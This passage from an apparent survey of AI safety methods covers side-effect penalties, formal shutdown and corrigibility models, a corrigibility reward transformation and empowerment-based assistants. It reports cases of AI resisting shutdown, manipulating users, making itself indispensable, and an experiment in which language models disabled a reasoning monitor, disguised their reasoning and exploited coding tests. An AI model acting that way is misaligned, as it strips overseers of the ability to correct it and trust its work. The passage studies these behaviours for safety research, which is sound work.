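The agent takes the sushi because the starting state can't be restored once the sushi is eaten. It puts the vase back because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. Stepwise inaction avoids this by penalizing each action only once.

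The stepwise inaction baseline can still fail when doing nothing is itself disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent does nothing at any moment, the car crashes and the coffee spills, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

The full version of attainable utility preservation, which looked several steps ahead, behaved well in all five of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds. It avoided trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing its own rescue of a vase and interfering with a pallet on its way to a person. An agent with the original form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the choice of baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and expected relative reachability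 to pass too if it used the same baseline and also counted gains.

Penalizing gains in an agent's abilities, as well as losses, discourages it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down will have no abilities left if it does nothing, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But a penalty on every change also discourages improvements. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its other work. People would want it to capture the carbon dioxide, but the penalty would discourage it.

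### Larger worlds

A grid world with a few dozen states and one opportunity for harm is a very easy test. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones, and they measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary reward function, derived from random exploration with a neural network.

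The results varied by task. On the task with cells that appeared at random, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty and earned 111% of its reward. On an easy building task, it caused about 28% of the side effects. Adding more green cells raised this to 63% and reduced the agent's reward. On a task of removing red cells, the penalty reduced side effects by only a quarter. A cruder method, which penalised any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects there, but it usually earned no reward where new cells kept appearing.

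The agents were tested mainly in the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. Here too, λ had to be set carefully, because an agent with a high enough penalty stopped moving altogether. These experiments showed that the method could work outside tiny grids, but the agents were small and trained from scratch to play a game.

AI systems that do office work through software tools still cause damage that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where the agent achieved what the user had requested. Ambiguous instructions made side effects more likely, but the rate was still 8.4% on tasks that contained a trap and no ambiguity. The benchmark did not test whether attainable utility preservation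 would have prevented these side effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, partly because the original has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

### Whose options the penalties protect

Like attainable utility preservation, relative reachability protects only the agent's own options, because R measures which states the agent itself could reach. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes this limit of attainable utility preservation, and *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism of both methods.

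The agent can keep its options while a person loses theirs, or lose options while a person gains them. If a workshop has only one key and a robot keeps it, the robot loses no options, but everybody else is locked out. If the robot gives the key away, it loses options and is penalized for helping. The AI that hands over its money and shuts down would also be penalized. Shutting down reduces all its Q_i to zero, so the penalty is λ, however much the person gains.

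Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead reward an agent according to how well others will be able to do after it has finished. One version discourages harm without encouraging help. For each possible goal, it takes the person's prospects at the start or the end, whichever are lower, and weights them by how likely the goal is. It then adds up the results, so improvements beyond the starting point earn nothing.

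Suppose that A, B and C are equally likely and that the baseline is the person's prospects without an AI. The idle assistant and the general helper both score about 0.467. The single-goal assistant scores 0.133, because its gain on C does not count. The trade-off assistant scores 0.463, losing about 0.003 because it slightly reduces the person's prospects on A. The agent weighs this score against its task reward, so it might accept such a small loss, whereas strict non-obstruction would rule out the trade-off assistant.

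This reward protects the right people, but to calculate it the agent needs estimates of how well others would do from each final state. Designers therefore need a model of people, which the penalties on the agent's own abilities did not require.

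## Non-obstruction and the ability to shut an AI down

Turner argued informally that corrigibility is a means to non-obstruction. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) turns the argument into a mathematical model and proves a version of it.

The model concerns the shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes it as the problem of designing agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. These requirements conflict because an AI can rarely achieve its goal once it is off, and an AI that is better at pursuing its goal could more easily keep people away from the button.

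### A chatbot and its off switch

In Carey and Everitt's model, the AI acts first, and the person then decides whether to request shutdown. The AI responds, then either stops or keeps running, and the person receives some utility U. H = 0 means the person has requested shutdown, and S = 0 means the AI and any other agents it has created have stopped. The AI's response and the shutdown are separate steps because an AI that has built uncontrollable helpers might try to obey and still fail to stop them.

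Their example is a very capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. A user is equally likely to like or dislike the conversation. If the chatbot keeps running, a user who likes the conversation gets a utility of 1 and a user who dislikes it gets −1. If the chatbot is shut down, either user gets 0. Without manipulation, users ask for shutdown exactly when they dislike the conversation. Manipulation reverses this, so that they ask for shutdown exactly when they like it.

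| Before the request | After the request | User likes talking | User dislikes talking | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate | Obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates | Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates | Obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Either | Always keeps running | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Either | Always shuts down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Carey and Everitt compare the policies in the top two rows, which they call respect-obey and manipulate-invert. The other rows follow from the same equations. Under manipulate-invert, the chatbot's interference leads users to request the reverse of what they want, but the chatbot knows this and does the opposite of what they ask. Only respect-obey leaves users in charge of the chatbot, but expected utility cannot distinguish the two policies because users do equally well under both, given the values they happen to have.

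### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An AI is obedient if it is certain to shut down when the person requests it:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The expression do(H = 0) means that the request is set directly, whether or not the person would ever have made it. Obedience therefore covers requests the person may never make.

A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they would be better off with the AI stopped, given what they can observe:

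E[U | observations] < E[U if S = 0 | observations] ⟹ H = 0

A vigilant person may also request shutdown needlessly, and someone who always requests it is vigilant by definition. The AI must ensure vigilance with probability 1, so it cannot use lies, threats or silence to stay on when the person would be better off if it shut down.

Finally, an AI is cautious if shutting it down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero:

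E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

Carey and Everitt call an AI that meets all these conditions shutdown instructable, their version of corrigible. The respect-obey chatbot qualifies. A chatbot that manipulates users and then obeys them does not ensure vigilance, because users who dislike the conversation don't ask it to stop. The manipulate-invert chatbot fails the obedience condition but satisfies the definition of vigilance, because it already stops for users who dislike the conversation, so they have nothing to gain by asking.

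Vigilance is therefore compatible with some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person could leave it running because they are still better off on balance. An instructable AI might even manipulate somebody into being vigilant. Soares and colleagues had asked that a corrigible AI not attempt to manipulate its programmers at all, which is a condition on what the AI is trying to do. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern only behaviour and its consequences, which are easier to test.

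Together, the conditions make a policy "beneficial", which in their paper means that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof compares the AI's actual behaviour with shutdown:

1. Whenever the person would be better off with the AI stopped, vigilance means that they ask and obedience means that it stops. They then get the utility of shutdown.
2. In every other situation, they do at least as well with the AI's actual behaviour as they would with shutdown.
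3. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U if S = 0], and caution makes the right-hand side at least zero.

This is far from active benefit. Zero utility represents a neutral level, so an AI that does nothing and then shuts down counts as beneficial. The chatbot that never shuts down also counts as beneficial because its expected utility is exactly zero, even though it harms half its users. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes the same result more modestly as a guarantee that the AI will not harm its overseer.

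Designers can set the zero of the utility scale at any level they require. But raising it makes caution more demanding, because the person must reach the new level even if the AI shuts down. If zero meant "clearly better off than without the AI", a cautious AI would need to have secured that improvement before anyone could switch it off. The theorem can be used to preserve such a benefit, but not to show where it would come from.

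### When people change their minds

A person who controls an AI should still be able to control it after a change of mind. Carey and Everitt use this idea to define non-obstruction in their model. They take a list of alternative utility functions, each paired with a way the person might behave if they had it. The AI is non-obstructive if, for every pair on the list, it "weakly outperforms shutdown":

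E[U] ≥ E[U if S = 0]

The comparison is "at least", so an AI passes if the person does exactly as well as they would with shutdown. Shutdown is a different baseline from Turner's off state, because the AI has already acted by the time it shuts down.

By their Theorem 14, an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of mind that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the person remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. This condition excludes, for example, a change in which a user comes to dislike the chatbot but no longer pays enough attention to ask it to stop.

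To prove that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction, suppose that the person's values and behaviour change. The person is still vigilant, because the theorem considers only changes that preserve vigilance. The AI is still obedient, because obedience depends on what happens after a request and not on who made it or why. The first two steps of the earlier proof, which don't rely on caution, then show that the person does at least as well as with shutdown.

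The proof in the other direction constructs a person whom a disobedient or manipulative AI would obstruct. If the AI sometimes ignores a request, this person makes that request and suffers an enormous loss whenever the AI ignores it. If the AI sometimes prevents vigilance, this person suffers an enormous loss exactly when they should have asked for shutdown but didn't, and the AI kept running. The loss can be set large enough to outweigh everything else the AI does for them, so they would do better with shutdown.

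The result partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture, made in a comment on Turner's proposal, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. It seems to conflict with Turner's example of the hidden AI that harms nobody but cannot be corrected, but the two count different sets of goals. The proof includes people for whom being disobeyed is as bad as the argument requires, and the hidden AI would obstruct them. Under Turner's definition, designers could reasonably leave such people's goals out of the set. Obedience is therefore necessary only if non-obstruction covers a very wide range of goals, some of them extreme.

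To see how much a working off switch can achieve, suppose that each of the four assistants is obedient, that the person can tell immediately how it will affect their goal, and that shutting it down restores the chances they had without any AI.

| With a working off switch | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C (actual goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle assistant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| General helper | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
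| Single-goal assistant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Trade-off assistant | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All four assistants are now non-obstructive. Someone who wanted A would turn off the single-goal assistant and keep a 0.6 chance of getting it, rather than 0.1. The trade-off assistant is non-obstructive even if no small losses are tolerated. Being able to turn an assistant off is an attractive answer to the objection that non-obstruction excludes the most useful assistants, but it works only if people can judge an assistant before it does anything irreversible. It also doesn't favour the useful assistants. Someone who wants C has a 0.95 chance with two of the assistants and 0.2 with the other two, yet all four count as non-obstructive under the theorem.

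### Indispensable AIs and presumptuous ones

Suppose the single-goal assistant acts before anybody can respond and takes control of everything that a person pursuing A depends on. The person's chance of success is 0.1 while the assistant runs and would be 0.05 if it stopped, so a vigilant person leaves it on. Because the person does better with the assistant running than after shutdown, it is non-obstructive in Carey and Everitt's sense, even though the person's chance was 0.6 before it arrived.

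An AI can satisfy the definition by making itself indispensable. This assistant would fail with Turner's baseline, because we would then compare 0.1 with the original 0.6. It would also violate caution if zero utility represented the person's original prospects, since shutdown now leaves them well below that level. This is why Carey and Everitt include caution in shutdown instructability, although their theorem about non-obstruction does not require it.

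An AI can also shut down whenever it should and still be obstructive. Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it is certain to shut down whenever the person would be better off if it did, whether or not they ask. The manipulate-invert chatbot meets this standard because it works out which users dislike it and shuts down for them.

Now suppose a user no longer cares about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to do as they say. They get 1 if it follows their request and −1 if it does not. The chatbot still does the opposite of every request, so their expected utility is −1. If it shut down every time, it would comply with half of their requests by accident, and their expected utility would be 0. The chatbot was right about what users originally wanted, but a user who now wants something else cannot redirect it.

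Shutdown alignment does have the practical advantage that nobody needs to watch the AI constantly. Combined with caution, it also guarantees an expected utility of at least zero. An AI that is unsure what people want may be able to achieve shutdown alignment only by letting them make an informed request and then following it. Carey and Everitt prove this for a cautious AI if it does not always shut down, its decision determines whether it stops, and it can never rule out that shutdown is better when somebody requests it or is no longer vigilant. The result does not apply to the chatbot, because it can infer exactly what the user wants from the reversed request. Assistance games, in which an AI maximises a person's utility while uncertain what that utility is, are meant to produce shutdown alignment in this sense, but they can fail if the AI starts with mistaken beliefs about how the person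 behaves.

### The values come back in

Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all of human value. But vigilance and caution both refer to U, the person's true utility function, so checking whether someone should have requested shutdown requires knowing whether shutdown would have been better for them.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge this difficulty. They propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If some policy meets those constraints, the algorithm is guaranteed to find a shutdown-instructable one. But to run it directly, designers would need an accurate model of the world and the person's utility function. If they had the utility function, they could build an AI to maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful. Corrigibility is meant to protect people when designers get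 the utility function wrong, so Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that needs the right one is not a satisfactory solution.

Some older methods avoid this requirement but give weaker guarantees. Utility indifference gives the AI a compensating reward if somebody asks it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the request. But the AI has no reason to prepare for shutdown, and it might create helpers that nobody can stop. Causal indifference removes the problem with helpers by making the AI prepare for both possible instructions as if its actions could not affect which one it receives. Neither method gives the AI a reason to keep people informed, so it may still mislead them for some other purpose and leave them unable to tell when they should turn it off.

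Carey and Everitt expect that designers will have to approximate vigilance and caution. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the person, interpretability tools could help detect lying, and attainable utility preservation could encourage small or reversible actions. The theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of that. It is an open question how close an approximation must be to be safe enough in practice.

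Obedience does not depend on human values, but somebody must still define shutdown. Switching the AI off may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt say that the AI would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. This is much more complicated than switching off a machine.

### Correction as the only goal

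One response is to make corrigibility the AI's goal instead of a constraint on some other goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that a foundation model's sole overriding objective should be to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide and correct it. "Empower" has its everyday meaning here and refers to the principal's ability to understand, change and control the AI, rather than to the number of things they can achieve in life.

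Such an AI would accept shutdown or a new goal without resistance, and would not want to protect any objective beyond its corrigibility to the principal. It would explain its reasoning and point out its own possible flaws, which should help the principal stay vigilant. It would also ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. If its principal asked it to maximise company profits, it would first ask about the timescale and the acceptable methods, and make sure the principal could stop it later.

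Potham and Harms hope that corrigibility will reinforce itself, because an AI that already wants to be correctable has a reason to help its principal make it more correctable. Their paper, a preprint submitted to a workshop, presents this as a hypothesis, without proofs or experimental results. They propose training models with examples of corrigible behaviour, human feedback and a formal measure of corrigibility, then testing whether the behaviour persists in models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Later tests would check whether a model drops earlier instructions when its principal gives conflicting ones, and whether it only pretends to comply.

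Their suggested training examples show how little the objective has to do with benefit. In one, an AI closes a refrigerator door it finds open, because its principal can warm the food later if they meant to leave the door open but cannot restore food that has spoiled. In this example, whether the result matches the principal's desires is irrelevant in itself. In another, the principal asks for pictures of cats. The pictures have no obvious bearing on anyone's ability to correct the AI, but it draws them because verbal commands are one way the principal corrects it. Under this objective, the AI therefore does useful work out of obedience, and the quality of the outcome depends on what the principal asks for.

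Other examples make the drawback clearer. If the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, Potham and Harms call this a failure of corrigibility. They say the same of an AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Both judgements are correct by their definition, since the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. But other people the AI affects must rely on the principal's conscience. Potham and Harms recommend certifying principals, auditing them and holding them legally accountable, along with technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. The technical limits may well be sensible, but they bring back some of the fixed values that a single objective of corrigibility was meant to replace.

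### Rewarding an AI as though it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, ICML 2026) describes a method that keeps an AI's original goal but changes how training rewards the AI. The method is meant to work for nearly any goal, so designers don't need to know human values before they can make an AI correctable.

In an example from the paper, to reach a target, a robot must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If designers forbid the robot to refuse shutdown, it has a reason to detour to press the button. Rewarding it for shutting down instead gives it a reason to trigger the request deliberately.

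The transformation first gives the AI a free choice between accepting and refusing each update to its goal, where shutdown counts as an update. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. The AI then receives a reward as soon as it selects an action, before the action takes effect:

R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a with refusal) + δ × [1 if the AI accepts updates, 0 if it refuses]

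Q_G is the total reward the AI could expect under its original goal G if it took the action and refused any update that came with it. The AI receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts the update, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts. It is trained to maximize only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing from staying switched on to collect more later.

As a made-up example, suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1 point. The direct route takes four steps, and after two steps it crosses the tile, which triggers a shutdown request half the time. The detour to the button takes six steps in total. Each plan counts as a single action, and δ is 0.1.

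| Plan | Original reward | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 2 | 6.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse | 4 | 4 |
| Press the button first and accept | 4 | 4.1 |

Under the original goal, the AI does best by refusing shutdown, and pressing the button is better than risking shutdown. After the transformation, it does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown if the request comes. Because the AI can now freely refuse, the detour to the button wastes effort, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better than refusing.

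Hudson calls a goal corrigible when the AI's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels were guaranteed not to affect its goal. The main theorem shows that the transformation produces such a goal from any original goal that places no intrinsic value on which goals the AI has. It also shows that the AI performs as well as before until somebody requests an update, assuming that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the AI has. Further results show that no other corrigible goal does better by the standard of the original one, and that the AI has no incentive to resist an interruption halfway through an action. A small loophole remains when blocking updates would not set back the AI's goal at all, because the AI then has no strict reason to avoid blocking them. Designers must therefore make sure that interfering with the update channel always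 sets the goal back at least slightly.

In a version of the robot's world with both designated and undesignated shutdown channels, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour, while the other training methods almost never did. In another world, where an agent picked fruit and could receive an update to its goal, a large reward for accepting updates performed about as well overall as the transformation, though it sometimes led the agent to ignore ripe fruit to go and trigger an update.

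Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson asked them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4% of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. These results come from prompting. Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust but has not yet tested this. Even a 1% rate would be too high for Carey and Everitt's theorem, because an overseer whose monitor is disabled cannot be relied on to ask for shutdown when they should.

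The models still tried to exploit the tests in 92.2% of cases under the transformed goal, compared with 91.7% under the ordinary one. The transformation stopped them from evading the monitor, but their underlying goal was still to pass the tests by any means that worked. Hudson notes that the method covers only obedience among Carey and Everitt's conditions, and that vigilance and caution would have to come from the original goal. A single-goal assistant with a transformed reward would let somebody who wanted A replace its goal or turn it off. Until they did, it would keep their chance of getting A at 0.1, and any damage it had already done might be permanent.

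## Empowerment as information between actions and outcomes

Non-obstruction protects what a person can already do, so an assistant can satisfy it by doing nothing. Empowerment requires the assistant to widen what the person can bring about. Designers still don't need to know the person's goal, but they must measure how much difference the person's actions can make. The usual measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication.

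Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced this measure as a general motive for animals and robots that have no particular task. They saw control over the future as the common feature of things that are useful for many ends, such as money, high status in a group of chimpanzees and a large number of available moves in the board game Othello. They summed up the motive as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

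### Choices measured in bits

Suppose a person can press one of four buttons, and each button always lights its own lamp. Someone who sees only the lamp can tell which button the person pressed. If all four buttons were equally likely, the observer learns 2 bits of information, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick out one of four possibilities.

Mutual information measures how much an action and an outcome reveal about each other:

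I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the person's action and S is the state that follows. The entropy of S, H(S) = −Σ_s p(s) × log2 p(s), measures how uncertain the observer is about S before learning what the person did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the four buttons, H(S) is 2 bits and H(S | A) is 0, so the mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A), is 2 bits.

This number depends on how often the person presses each button. If they always press the first one, the observer can predict the lamp in advance, H(S) is 0 and so is the mutual information, even though the other three buttons still work. To measure what the person could do, one takes the largest mutual information over every way of distributing their choices. This maximum is the channel capacity:

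C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Channel capacity is the most information that a telephone line or other channel can carry. In empowerment, the person is the sender, the world is the channel, and the later state is the message that comes out.

If k actions have k distinct and certain outcomes, the capacity is log2 k bits, so two such actions give 1 bit and eight give 3. An action with the same outcome as another adds no capacity. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result has no control over the world.

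Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose there are two buttons and two lamps, and each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp otherwise. With the buttons equally likely, H(S) is still 1 bit, but H(S | A) is now −0.9 × log2 0.9 − 0.1 × log2 0.1, or about 0.47, so the capacity falls to 0.53 bits. It would be zero if each button lit the wrong lamp half the time. If each button instead lit neither lamp one time in ten and its own lamp otherwise, the capacity would be higher, at 0.9 bits, because the observer could see when a button had failed.

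When each action has only one possible outcome, it is enough to count the distinct states a person can reach. When outcomes are noisy, researchers usually find the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013). The algorithm starts by treating all actions as equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average result.

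### What a person could do and what they do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in another 2005 paper titled *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment over n steps as the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to what it senses at the end:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions that the agent chooses in advance and carries out without looking at the results along the way. S_{t+n} is the agent's sensor reading after the last action.

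In one of their examples, an agent on an open grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log2 61, or 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby blocks some routes and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. But if the agent can't perceive the pushable box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits.

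The figure therefore depends on which parts of the world the sensor covers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects the parts of the future state an agent wants to control. Somebody has to pick those parts, even though the definition of empowerment includes no goals.

Empowerment concerns potential influence, so it does not depend on what the agent goes on to do. Effective empowerment drops the maximisation and measures the information that a person's actions carry under their actual behaviour. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define it as a running total:

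EE(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ_t γᵗ × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here π_H is the person's policy, π_R is the assistant's, a_t is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later terms count for less. Because the formula sums over all time steps, an assistant can score higher by reducing the person's influence now if that increases it enough later.

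Empowerment and effective empowerment are easy to confuse. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment, even if it never chooses to leave. This is true of empowerment, but a key that nobody uses adds nothing under the formula for effective empowerment.

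The difference matters most for people who know what they want. Someone who always takes the same action in a given situation has zero effective empowerment, even if the action always succeeds, because an observer who knows the situation learns nothing new from the action.

### The four assistants in bits

To apply the definition to the running example, suppose the person can pursue A, B or C, and either reaches the goal they pursue or ends up with nothing. The chances of success determine the capacity of this channel.

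| | Chances for A, B and C | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, or idle assistant | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.78 bits |
| General helper | 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.93 bits |
| Single-goal assistant | 0.1, 0.1, 0.95 | 0.91 bits |
| Trade-off assistant | 0.59, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.43 bits |

The trade-off assistant scores much higher than the others, so this measure, unlike non-obstruction, allows a small loss on one goal. The idle assistant also gets no credit. But the general helper scores slightly higher than the single-goal assistant, even though this person wants C and only the single-goal assistant helps with it.

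More oddly, the single-goal assistant raises empowerment even though it cuts the chances for A and B from 0.6 to 0.1. With this assistant, pursuing C nearly always brings C, and pursuing A or B nearly always brings nothing. The person therefore has a fairly reliable choice between two outcomes, because getting nothing counts as an outcome like any other. If the person always pursues C, their effective empowerment is zero with every assistant in the table.

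### Training an assistant without a goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants on a measure of this kind in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment") and tested one with real people. The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant watches a person, guesses their goal and helps them towards it. This can go badly if the guess is wrong or the real goal is not among those the assistant considers.

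Their assistant learns by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. At each step it receives

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers anything else the designers want, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c sets how much that estimate counts. To make the estimate, the assistant needs to know which actions the person could take and what would follow from them, but not which ones the person prefers.

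In the first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a small grid. The person tried to walk straight to a goal square, and the assistant could move the blocks but wasn't given the goal's location. The assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random paths and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks. The table gives the results over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

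| Assistant's method | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, right one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Cheaper substitute for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
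| Assistant told the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked best when the assistant had a short, correct list of goals. With a long or incorrect list, the assistant sometimes put a block on the person's goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so both were stuck. An assistant trying to increase empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the person's way. But because that assistant didn't guess the goal, it cleared space in general rather than the path the person needed, so the person reached the goal more slowly.

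Counting final states takes too long in a world with continuous positions and speeds, where almost no two states are exactly alike. Du and colleagues therefore adapted a sampling shortcut from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), by Salge, Glackin and Polani. Their version has three steps:

1. Start from the current state and simulate several sequences of random actions.
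2. Record the state in which each sequence ends.
3. Use the variance of these final states in place of empowerment.

The variance is large if random actions can lead to very different places. It differs from both channel capacity and effective empowerment, and it can be misleading when some states are noisier than others, because random disturbances also spread out the final states.

### Landing a spacecraft with help

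The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The player shared the controls with an AI copilot that saw the craft's movements and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. Du and colleagues compared a copilot rewarded only for landing in the right place with one that also received the variance bonus, calculated from ten simulated paths.

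The copilots first trained with simulated pilots that had various faults. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games on its own, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. With a pilot that kept repeating its last action, the two copilots did about equally well, landing successfully in 38.4% of games with the ordinary copilot and 37.3% with the empowerment copilot.

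Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 practice games. They did not know how the copilots differed, and the order varied between players. On average, they succeeded in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The empowerment copilot tended to slow and steady the craft, which left the player free to steer it towards the flags.

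Players also agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7 against 5.55 for the other copilot. They rated their own control over the lander at 4.7 against 3.6, but that difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The lack of a significant difference is slightly awkward for a method meant to increase control. The study is still good evidence that a crude empowerment bonus can help real people with a hard task. It does not show that empowerment is enough without a goal, because both copilots also earned reward for landing between the flags.

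### Counting the choices that remain

Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed a simpler quantity in 2022. According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant in Franzmeyer's work tries to maximise the number of choices open to another agent, and the calculation uses only that agent's states, not its actions. This is convenient when an assistant can see where a person is but not exactly what they are doing.

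When each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. When outcomes depend on chance, it can be lower. Suppose a faulty lift takes a passenger to one of ten floors at random, whichever button they press. The passenger may end up in ten different states, but their empowerment is zero because their choice of button makes no difference. An assistant that looked only at the spread of final states could mistake this passenger for someone with ten options. Du and colleagues' variance measure has the same weakness.

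### Learning influence from experience

Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in larger worlds, where simulating many futures is too slow. Their assistant learns from records of what happened while it and the person acted together. They call the method empowerment via successor representations, or ESR, and it works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to pick out the future state that really followed from a given situation, among decoys taken from other records. This network sees the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
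2. Train another network on the same task without showing it the person's action.
3. Subtract the second network's score for a future state from the first network's score.
4. Use the difference as the assistant's reward, and keep updating the networks as new records come in.

Training of this kind is called contrastive because the networks learn by telling true pairs from false ones. Apart from a constant that does not affect what the assistant learns, the difference in scores estimates

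log [P(future state | state, both actions) / P(future state | state, assistant's action)]

If learning a kitchen hand's next move raises the probability that a soup will be ready soon from 40% to 80%, the ratio of the two probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. The average of such logarithms is the mutual information in the formula for effective empowerment. The assistant therefore gets more reward when the person's actions make a bigger difference to what happens next, and nobody has to specify a model of the person or the world.

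Myers and colleagues first tested ESR and AvE on the grid with a trapped person, increasing the number of blocks. With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar results, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR earned much higher rewards, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two players pass ingredients and prepare dishes. A program trained to imitate human play played the human's role. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

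| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

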